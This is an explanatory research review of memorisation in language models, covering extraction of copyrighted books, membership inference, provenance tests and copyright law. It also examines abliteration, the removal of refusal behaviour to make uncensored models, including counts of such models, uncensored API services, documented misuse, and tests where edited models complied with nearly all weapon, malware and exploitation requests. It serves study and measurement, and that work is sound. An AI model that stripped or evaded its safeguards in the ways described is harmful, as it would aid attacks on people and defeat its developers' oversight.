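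Barbero and colleagues had OLMo 2 13B generate text, rather than scoring known texts by teacher forcing. They prompted it with only the special tokens that open a user's message in its chat template. The template first appears in post-training, so the model associates it with post-training data. It generated a user's request and then an answer.

The researchers compared each output with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning. A character-by-character comparison found almost no matches. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, and counted an output as memorised if its similarity to a training example was at least 0.95. By a conservative estimate, this method found ten times as many matches as the character comparison. In one case, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed some of the incorrect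 multiple-choice options. The similarity was 0.699 by the character comparison and 0.986 by the embedding comparison.

High similarity is weaker evidence of memorisation than a high $p_z$. Two arithmetic questions of the same type have similar meanings even if the model has seen only one of them. Ordinary output also has quite high similarity to training data. When the prompt contained only the token that marks the start of a text, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857. Adding the user marker raised it only to 0.892.

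Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning does not directly train a model to predict the questions. They compared the probability of each training question before and after this stage. Many questions had become more likely, and the probability of some had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

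The extracted data was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues used another model to filter OLMo's outputs, then trained a fresh copy of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of them. It scored higher than a copy trained on the original data on GSM8K (78.5% against 73.8%) and about the same on MMLU, but much lower on an instruction-following test (50.3% against 66.2%). A competitor could therefore recover much of the benefit of a developer's post-training data without seeing the data.

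### Was a text in the training data?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, regardless of whether the model can recite it. That may be enough for an author who suspects that a developer trained on her book. The basic method measures the model's average loss on the text, which is low when the model gives the actual tokens high probability. Texts with unusually low loss are more likely to be members of the training data. Min-K%++, a more elaborate method, uses only the most surprising tokens and compares each one's probability with the model's full output vector at that position.

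Hubble provides a fair test of these methods because its developers know exactly which passages they included in its training data. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using passages from unpopular books. Each figure is the chance that the method ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

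| Copies in the training data | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The methods work well on passages with at least 64 copies in the training data and are nearly useless on a passage that occurs once. Our author could learn something if her book was widely copied on the web, but probably not if the developer trained on a single copy.

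Some earlier results looked better because of a flaw in the test. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members. Several studies cited by Wei and colleagues, including one by Duan and colleagues, found that the two groups are easy to tell apart without using the model, for example by the dates they mention. On a random split of Pythia's data, where no such clues exist, most methods did only slightly better than chance. Cooper's comparison with books from 2025 also relies on publication dates, but the gap was far too large for a difference in subject matter to explain.

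Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model can establish that the passage was in its training data. A failed extraction proves little about whether a text was used for training, since Meta trained on *Sandman Slim* and hardly any of the book can be extracted.

### Tracing a model's origin

A single passage often leaves too weak a trace for membership inference, but the combined traces of many thousands of passages can reveal which model another model came from. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test that does this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a manuscript written over erased text that is still faintly visible.

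The test depends on the same effect of timing that appears in Hubble. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo 2 7B trained on a new text once. Its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. Because this gain fades over time, a model at the end of training tends to give slightly higher probability to texts it saw recently. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the probabilities from a separately trained model should not follow the order in which the first model saw the texts.

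Suppose developer A wants to know whether model B is a modified version of her own. She takes a random sample of her training texts $x_i$, each with its position $t_i$ in the training order, and calculates

$$\rho\left(\log \frac{P_B(x_i)}{P_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

Here $P_B$ is the probability model B gives the text, and $P_0$ is the probability an unrelated reference model gives it. Including $P_0$ corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is positive if texts from later in the training order tend to have higher values. If B is unrelated to A's model, the correlation should be close to zero.

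The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can distinguish even a small one from chance. The test statistic is roughly $\rho\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ texts. With 1,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 gives a value of 0.63, which chance would exceed more than a quarter of the time. With 78,000 texts of 64 tokens each, or about 5 million tokens, the same correlation gives 5.6, which chance would exceed about once in 90 million times.

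Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made from Pythia and OLMo base models by fine-tuning or by averaging the weights of several versions. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. Three small Pythia models gave much weaker results, but their fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also exposed an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training. The developers say they trained the model on a version of The Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities match the order of the version with duplicates.

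This could help to identify uncensored models of unknown origin. The researchers did not report results for abliterated models, but careful abliteration changes a model's probabilities on ordinary text much less than heavy fine-tuning does, so the traces should survive. The test would identify the training run that produced the base model, but not who removed the refusals or which of several chat versions they started from.

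Someone who has the unknown model's weights could also compare them with those of known models. The palimpsest test is more useful when a service hides the weights, and it works even if the service returns only text, because the tester can estimate the probabilities from samples. Its main limitation is that it requires the training data in its original order. Most developers keep this secret, although they could run the test themselves. Potts adds that the test does not detect a model that was only trained on another model's outputs, unless the number of outputs was enormous.

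### Do the weights contain a copy?

Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter* from half a sentence, which raises the legal question of whether the model contains a copy of the book. Lemley and Cooper explain that if it does, creating the model was infringement, and so is downloading it to a company's server, even if nobody asks it for the text. A fair use defence could still succeed. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that the model has been downloaded 1 million times, and each download could be an infringing distribution. US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, and might order infringing models to be destroyed.

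Removing the memorised text would be a milder remedy, but current methods are too imprecise. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of making a Hubble model forget selected passages, and all three also weakened its memory of similar passages it was supposed to keep.

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", or stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A file of 1s and 0s qualifies. Lemley and Cooper find the statute of little help beyond that. Under a literal reading, only the author or someone with the author's permission can fix a work, so an infringing copy would be impossible. Courts have ignored this problem.

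A language model's weights are fixed but its output can vary, which makes it hard to say whether the model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper compare language models with more familiar technologies. A compressed photograph is still a copy despite losing some detail, because the file produces the same image every time. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but it does not contain them all, because the user has to type every word. On this view, the answer depends on how much of the work the user must supply to get it out.

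They expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* and probably does not contain *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 matches a book, it seems odd to say the model stores that output without saying it also stores the other 999.

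Beam search can often produce in one attempt a nearly exact version of a passage that sampling would match only once in a thousand attempts, so no value of $p_z$ marks the boundary. Prompt length also matters. Lemley and Cooper put the extraction probability above 95% throughout *Harry Potter* with 50-token prompts. The earlier study's figures do not support this, since only 43.3% of the book reached a probability of even 50% with prompts of that length. Its probabilities came close to 100% only with longer prompts.

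Scholars disagree about whether extraction proves that a model contains a copy of the text. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann have argued that memorised text must be in the weights, since the model has nowhere else to get it, and that this meets the technical definition of a copy. The US Copyright Office takes a similar position. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to be evidence of a copy in the model. They compare it to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where a separate system turns the signals into a picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model generates the text itself. Their reply is convincing on the technical point that the model encodes the text, but it does not settle whether the law should call the encoding a copy. Lemley has represented AI companies in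 several of the cases he and Cooper discuss, including the one against Meta.

Courts have also reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and found that the model contained copies of them. That decision is under appeal. The same year, an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence, so their rulings conflict less directly than they seem to.

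As of August 2026, according to Lemley and Cooper, no US court had decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Judges had rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a "derivative work" of everything in its training data. In separate cases, two judges of the same federal court in California had also found that training a language model on books can be fair use, but their rulings concerned the copies a developer makes for training, not any copy that remains in the weights.

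A ruling that weights can be copies would affect open-weight developers most. A company that keeps its model private can argue that any copy inside is only an internal step towards producing new text. That argument is weaker for a developer that distributes the weights, because the model itself is the product. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly. They suggest that legislators may want to protect developers of these models, though perhaps not those who knowingly increased memorisation, for example by duplicating particular books in the training data.

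The same experiments make it harder for authors to sue as a group. In a US class action, the members must share the main legal and factual issues. But whether a model has memorised a book varies from book to book, even among books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while most of the other books by the authors suing Meta can hardly be extracted from it.

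## When does a memorisation experiment need an abliterated model?

Most memorisation experiments do not need an abliterated model. A researcher who scores a passage as plain text makes no request that the model could refuse. Abliteration is useful when the researcher has to ask a chat model for the text, the model refuses, and its developer has not published the base model. Even then, the edit can distort the result, because it also changes the probabilities the researcher wants to measure.

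### How a refusal can hide memorised text

In an invented example, a base model gives a passage a $p_z$ of 0.40, because the first token has a probability of 0.8 and the tokens after it have a combined probability of 0.5. The developer then trains the model as an assistant, and it learns to refuse requests to recite books. It now usually opens its reply with "Sorry" and gives the first token of the passage a probability of only 0.05.

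| Model | First token | All remaining tokens | $p_z$ | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Chat | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 119 |

The chat model's memorisation of the passage is unchanged, but $p_z$ is 16 times lower. Greedy decoding would never produce the passage, because it would always select the refusal.

The researcher can recover the hidden text by treating the first token as part of the prefix and scoring from the second token on. Both models then score 0.5. This works however unlikely the first token has become, because teacher forcing supplies it.

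Skipping one token is not always enough, because a chat model might start the passage and break off to refuse after a sentence. Looking at the probability of every token can help show why $p_z$ fell. A sharp drop at one position suggests a refusal or a different opening, while a small drop at every position suggests that training weakened the memory itself. Small drops can produce the same 16-fold drop in $p_z$ if each of 50 tokens becomes about 5% less likely.

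### When removing refusals helps

Whether abliteration is useful depends on how the researcher tests the model and which versions are available:

| Experiment | Is abliteration useful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing on plain text | No | There is no request to refuse |
| Any test of pre-training data, with a base model available | Usually not | The base model has seen the same data and has had no assistant training |
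| Teacher forcing on a reply in chat format | Rarely | Scoring from a later token usually avoids the refusal |
| Generating replies in chat format, with no base model available | Yes, if the model refuses | A refusal replaces the text the researcher wants to examine |

Some models, such as Qwen3 32B, have no public base version. Where one exists, it can't be used to study memorised post-training data, because it wasn't trained on any. Researchers may still not need abliteration to study this data, since Barbero and colleagues recovered some from chat models without removing their refusals.

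Finding near-copies requires generated text, but a local user can leave out the chat template and let even an instruction-tuned model continue plain text. An abliterated model is therefore needed mainly for questions about the chat format itself, such as how much of a song someone could get from an uncensored model just by asking for it.

Abliteration helps only if refusals hide the memorised text. In *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) asked two hosted models to continue 300 passages from the *Harry Potter* books. GPT-4 refused 13.65% of the time and GPT-4o 26.19%, so most replies were not refusals. A chat model can also summarise a passage, comment on it or continue it in its own words, and removing refusals would not directly change these behaviours.

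The edit may also leave refusals to recite copyrighted text in place. Editors usually calculate the refusal direction from harmful requests, which differ from requests for song lyrics. Many refusals of vague or impossible requests survived the edit in Joad's tests. If refusals to recite survive too, the editor would need to calculate a direction from requests for recitation.

### Does assistant training erase memorised text?

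The available evidence suggests that assistant training hides much of the text a model has memorised without erasing it. Llama 3.1 405B allows a direct test because Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same books, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it again.

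| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book's words reproduced |
|---|---|
| Base | up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Murakami's novels do not contain the text of the other books, so the model must have kept that text through its assistant training.

These percentages come from generated text and are not comparable with Cooper's figures. Liu and colleagues counted a word as reproduced if it was in a run of at least five words that matched the book, whereas Cooper's measure requires 50 exact tokens. Short runs can match by chance. When the researchers compared books with text that fine-tuned models had generated for unrelated books, the average score was 11%. The lowest score for the instruction-tuned Llama is therefore no better than chance.

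Their main experiment used two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1. They fine-tuned each model to turn plot summaries into full passages, then tested it with summaries of books left out of its fine-tuning data. The tests covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, sometimes with more than 460 words in a row.

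Those are the best results, and the averages are lower. The fine-tuned models reproduced an average of 35% of a book when trained on books by the same author, and 49% when trained on Murakami and tested on other authors. The two averages cover different books, so they do not show that training on a different author works better. In the tests on other authors, more than three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which chance cannot explain.

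Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models only needed to learn the task. They fine-tuned them on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and separately on machine-written stories, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf worked about as well as training on Murakami. Training on the machine-written stories produced only marginal gains and almost no long runs, a result they describe in their conference abstract as "near-zero extraction".

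They conclude that fine-tuning models on text they saw in pre-training, such as Woolf's novels, reactivates their memory of other books. That is plausible, but they tested only one target book. The machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, and training a model to write like those stories may by itself make it less likely to produce Atwood's sentences.

None of this shows that abliteration would have the same effect as fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the instruction when given a plot summary and wrote its own version of the scene, so there was no refusal to remove. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer such prompts with text from books, which abliteration does not do.

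In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. They tested nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, including two that the library added after the model's training cutoff. They gave the model 500 tokens of a book and compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the original. Their score was the number of distinct tokens the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

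The base model's median score was perfect for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and above 0.4 for four other books. The instruction-tuned model scored low on all nine. Fine-tuning it on 500 samples from other Gutenberg books raised its scores for the same five books, to about 0.9 for *Alice*. Its scores stayed low for the two recently added books and two obscure ones, so the model had not simply become better at guessing how old books continue. The same fine-tuning barely raised the base model's scores, which suggests that it had little hidden text to recover.

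Restoring the text took only a small change to the model. In a version fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, about 14% of the weights changed by more than 1%, and the larger changes were concentrated in the early layers. A change this small probably could not have put *Alice* back if assistant training had erased it.

When Ma and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned models, they gave the base model plain text but put the instruction-tuned model's input in a chat template. A chat model that receives a page of a novel as a user's message may reply to it instead of continuing it, so some of the difference between the models could come from the prompt format. Testing the instruction-tuned model on plain text as well would show how much.

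Kassem and colleagues found in 2024 that the prompt can reverse this kind of comparison. They tested several instruction-tuned models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, which other developers built from Meta's first Llama models. The instruction-tuned models seemed to reveal less than their base models when prompted with the opening of a training text, but they revealed as much or more when prompted with instructions that another language model had written and refined.

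Kassem and colleagues caution that their result doesn't imply that instruction-tuned models regurgitate more data. The base models did not receive the same kind of refined instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that instruction tuning increases memorisation. Their similarity score also rewards partial overlap. On one collection of books it was 23.3 for books in the training data and 16.7 for books outside it, so most of the overlap was not evidence of memorisation.

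Researchers have also extracted long passages of copyrighted books from several hosted models, in some cases only after a jailbreak.

No published study seems to have measured memorisation in an abliterated model. The experiments above used fine-tuning or different prompts to reveal hidden text, so we can only infer what abliteration would reveal.

### How the edit can distort the measurement

Even a slight edit to the model can change $p_z$ a lot. If it makes each of 50 tokens 1% less likely, $p_z$ falls by nearly 40%, because 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

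| Change in each token's probability | Change in $p_z$ over 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% lower | 5% lower |
| 1% lower | 39% lower |
| 5% lower | 92% lower |
| 1% higher | 64% higher |

A passage with a $p_z$ of 0.0015 counts as extracted under Cooper's threshold of 0.001. If each token's probability fell by 1%, the passage's $p_z$ would drop to about 0.0009 and it would no longer count, even though the original model had memorised it.

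Changes of this size are realistic. In Qwen2.5 7B, the most affected of Nanfack's six models, plain removal of the refusal direction raised perplexity enough to make the average token about 5% less likely. At that rate, a typical 50-token passage would become about 92% less likely.

Abliteration should affect strongly memorised text less than general text. Suppose an edit lowers the score of every true token by 0.1 relative to all the alternatives. A token with a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.989, because the alternatives were so unlikely, while a token with a probability of 0.871 falls to 0.859. The next table shows the effect on 50 such tokens.

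| Original probability of each token | Original $p_z$ | $p_z$ after the edit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 0.871 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 49% |

Testing an abliterated model should therefore still identify the passages that the original had memorised almost perfectly. The results are least reliable for passages near the threshold, and the count of extracted passages depends heavily on these.

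The usual KL divergence check would not catch this problem. If the true token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.891 and one other token gains the difference, the divergence at that position is about 0.0004, less than 1/200 of the usual limit of 0.1. Developers also usually check only the first token of a reply, which is little evidence of how the model predicts text in the middle of a novel.

The distortion is a much bigger problem for low values of $p_z$ than for high ones. Abliteration uses a few hundred requests and no text from the book, so it cannot teach the model a 50-token passage. If an abliterated model gives a long, distinctive passage a $p_z$ of 0.3, the original model had almost certainly memorised it. A low $p_z$ could mean that the edit damaged the memory, that the model still refuses, or that it never memorised the passage. Fine-tuning makes even a high value harder to interpret,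 because the fine-tuning data may contain quotations from the book being tested.

### How to design a fair comparison

A sound experiment would score the same passages with the base model, the original chat model and the abliterated model. It would test both chat models with plain text and chat-format prompts, to separate the effect of prompt format from the effect of refusal. A copy of the chat model with a random direction removed would be a useful extra control, because it would show how much $p_z$ changes when an arbitrary direction is removed.

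The following results are invented. They show what a researcher might see if refusal alone had hidden a passage.

| Model | Memorised passage, plain text | Memorised passage, chat format | Unseen passage, either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | not tested | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Original chat model | 0.38 | 0.025 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Random direction removed | 0.36 | 0.024 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Abliterated | 0.34 | 0.31 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

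In chat format, $p_z$ rises from 0.025 to 0.31 when the researcher removes the refusal direction, but not when she removes a random one, so refusal was suppressing the passage. The edit also does some damage, lowering $p_z$ from 0.38 to 0.34 in the plain-text column, where there was no refusal to remove. If the abliterated model had stayed near 0.025 in chat format but had a high $p_z$ on plain text, the likely explanation would be a surviving refusal or some other behaviour specific to chat.

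The unseen passages should be similar in style and length to the memorised ones, and the researcher should run them through every model, because a baseline from a single model would miss differences in how the models ordinarily write. When Ma and colleagues let each model write at length from the opening of a book, the instruction-tuned Llama scored higher than either base model on the two recently added books. They suggest that instruction tuning may bring out newer material. A simpler explanation is that their score rises with shared vocabulary, and one model's ordinary prose may share more words with a book than another's.

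Olmo 3 would be a good model for this experiment, because a researcher could search its public training data to confirm which passages the model had seen and how often. She should choose the passages before looking at any results and include some near the threshold. Reporting the change in $p_z$ for each passage would also help, because gains and losses could cancel out in an average.

If the experiment also uses generated replies, the researcher should sort them into refusals, paraphrases and copies. Abliteration should reduce the refusals, but only an increase in copies would show that refusals had been preventing the model from reproducing memorised text. She should compare each reply with the whole book, not just the passage she asked for. In Liu's tests, about 40% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book.

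## What harm do uncensored local models make possible, and what has been documented?

When an uncensored model runs on the user's own computer, no provider sees the requests or can close an account, and nobody can withdraw the file. Researchers have shown that uncensored models are numerous and easy to make, but they have much less evidence that these models have caused serious harm, partly because local use leaves few records.

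### How many uncensored models are there?

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. The report also cites research showing that abliterated models on the site now outnumber models uncensored by other methods. That research is by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and supported by the Department of Homeland Security.

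Other totals differ because researchers count different things. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and trained a classifier to find more, using each model's description and its links to other models and datasets. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in its survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, separates original uncensored models from repackaged copies. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a research paper from the security company Alice, counts models tagged "abliterated".

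| Source | What it counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 | July 2025 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | 3,471 | March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 | March 2026 |
| Orr | Models tagged "abliterated" | over 4,800 | March 2026 |
| WXXI News | Abliterated models | over 6,000 | May 2026 |

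A compressed copy stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies per original, so the 6,000 listings probably represent far fewer distinct models.

Lin and colleagues' total includes many models that were never taught to refuse, and only 548 abliterated ones. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in their collection. Five of the ten are base models, such as Mistral 7B, and none is abliterated, so their download figures are a poor measure of demand for abliteration. Orr puts downloads of models tagged "abliterated" at more than 3.5 million, although one person may download a model many times.

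Production rose after the release of Heretic, the automated tool from Young's comparison. 10a Labs estimates that developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Developers used Heretic to make 54% of the new originals in early 2026. The other 46% would be about 155 a month, so production by other methods seems to have risen too, unless many of the unlabelled models also came from Heretic. Orr used Heretic to edit six models on one consumer machine in under an hour.

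Deleting a model does little to stop its spread once people have copied it. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to other hosting platforms.

### Uncensored models as a service

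Users can also access uncensored models without running them locally. In September 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration.ai launched a service that lets customers query modified open-weight models through a browser or API. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, lists GLM-5.3 among them. Gizmodo reports that Abliteration.ai released its modified GLM-5.3 about a month after the Chinese developer Z.ai released the original.

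It is unclear how closely the company will watch for misuse. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises zero data retention by default and a system that lets customers set their own rules. According to SC Media, the company is working on preventing violence but does not yet have robust identity checks. One of its founders argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm.

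Venice.ai has a similar business. 10a Labs found that Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies that users can run locally. Venice.ai also sells access to a model edited with Heretic.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted language model services that anyone on the internet could reach. It reports unauthorised access and the generation of sensitive content among the risks. The total is not limited to uncensored models, so it does not show how many people run them.

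### What misuse have researchers documented?

The best-documented misuse involves services and software built on uncensored models, because researchers can inspect these directly. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used such models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some applications fall into more than one category.

One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it hosted role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised theirs to get around the rules. The researchers worked out from user discussions that two of the service's models were renamed versions of Dolphin.

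10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such applications and classified 14 (6%) as malicious.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of criminal use. The higher figure comes from a single pass by a language model, which no human checked. The model put the other 1,232 applications in an "ambiguous" category and none in a harmless one, although 16% of all the applications process documents. Two security professionals reviewed the smaller sample by hand and describe most of the software as locally hosted and benign in purpose. However, the 14 applications they classed as malicious all offered adult role-play or storytelling, some of which may be legal.

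Some of the software has a much clearer purpose. One GitHub user maintains two tools, both running on Dolphin, and describes them as aids for hacking and for generating malware. The tools show that their maker wanted to build software for attacks, but not whether anyone has used it successfully.

Evidence from criminal forums is weaker because sellers may lie about what their products contain or can do. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, identified two projects that used the open-weight model Pygmalion-13B. Lin and colleagues later searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. About 20 promoted applications, including WormGPT, whose seller claimed it ran on the openly available base model GPT-J. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a local alternative to a paid service.

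Most of these cases do not involve abliteration. Dolphin's creator mainly used further training, and GPT-J was never trained to refuse. Abliteration may add to the supply of models for such projects, but criminals already had others.

Individual users' claims are even harder to check. According to WXXI News, several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a person who wanted help with scam calls, according to Alice's research. These posts show interest, but WXXI reports no confirmation that a model gave useful help. It is also unclear from the word "uncensored" how the model's refusals were removed, or whether they were removed at all.

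Demonstrations of what a model will write don't show whether anyone has acted on its output. NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman who attended, said afterwards that people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. The demonstration alone cannot support that claim, which depends on whether a model's instructions are correct and a person could carry them out.

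None of these sources links an attack or an identifiable victim to an abliterated model. This may be partly because misuse of local models is harder to detect. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and create sexual deepfakes of children, despite the chatbots' safeguards. The company behind a hosted chatbot may have a record of the conversation, but if someone uses a local model, investigators may have to find and search the right computer before they learn that AI was involved.

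### How often do abliterated models comply?

Alice's test gives the highest compliance figures. Orr used Heretic's default settings to edit five ordinary chat models and Dolphin 3.0, which its developer had already trained to drop its restrictions. Orr then gave the models 110 direct requests about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the answers, and Alice checked its judgements manually.

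| Model | Refused before the edit | Complied after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.5% | 99.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 96.4% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 42.7% | 97.3% |

The first column includes partial answers, which Orr counted as refusals. Together, the five ordinary models complied with 5.8% of the requests before the edit and 98.0% afterwards. Dolphin's result shows that a model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse many requests.

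Alice sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in safeguards are weak. Its exact percentage may not apply elsewhere, but the large drop in refusals fits the academic results. Lin and colleagues tested 12 abliterated models on 55 harmful requests. The abliterated models complied 68.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the original models. A survey by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, reports a compliance rate of 74.1% for uncensored models in general.

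The counting method probably explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues searched each reply for 227 phrases typical of refusals, and in Young's comparison a phrase search found fewer answers than a trained classifier did.

How often an edited model complies also depends on the model, and new models may not all reach 98% compliance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared pairs of older and newer releases on 972 harmful requests that the editing tool had not been given. After edits that removed refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it.

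Orr states that the test measured compliance, not accuracy. Replies could be at most 512 tokens long, or a few hundred words.

### Does a willing model have the ability?

A model that no longer refuses may still give bad answers. This is hard to test directly on the most dangerous subjects because researchers cannot safely try out the instructions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment that instead used models trained to refuse harmless topics, where answers are easy to check. Jailbreaks made the models answer again but lowered their accuracy by as much as 92%. The figure may not apply to abliteration because these jailbreaks did not edit the models' weights.

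Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested small models' willingness and ability in computer security with 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for harmful help. Removing the refusal direction while the models ran raised their average score on the defensive tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, but it raised the share of harmful requests they complied with from 0.10 to 0.47.

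The second increase is large but uncertain, because with ten harmful requests and three models it corresponds to a rise from 3 to 14 replies out of only 30. The defensive tasks left less room for improvement if the models had seldom refused them. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so they may also have lacked the skill to do better.

An experiment in *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of model size more clearly. The team gave 70 safe programs to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked the models to introduce a specified, well-known security flaw. Three automated tools examined the results, and two researchers checked every program that any tool had flagged. The team repeated the experiment three times.

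| Model | Type of program | Refused, unedited | Succeeded, unedited | Succeeded, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Longer | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Shorter | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Shorter | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14B | Shorter | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

The abliterated models refused almost no requests. The 3-billion-parameter model still failed at least half the time, often because it copied the safe program unchanged or edited the wrong part. It had rarely refused before abliteration, so removing refusals could do little to improve its results. The 14-billion-parameter model had appeared incapable before abliteration because it refused every request, but afterwards it succeeded at nearly all of them.

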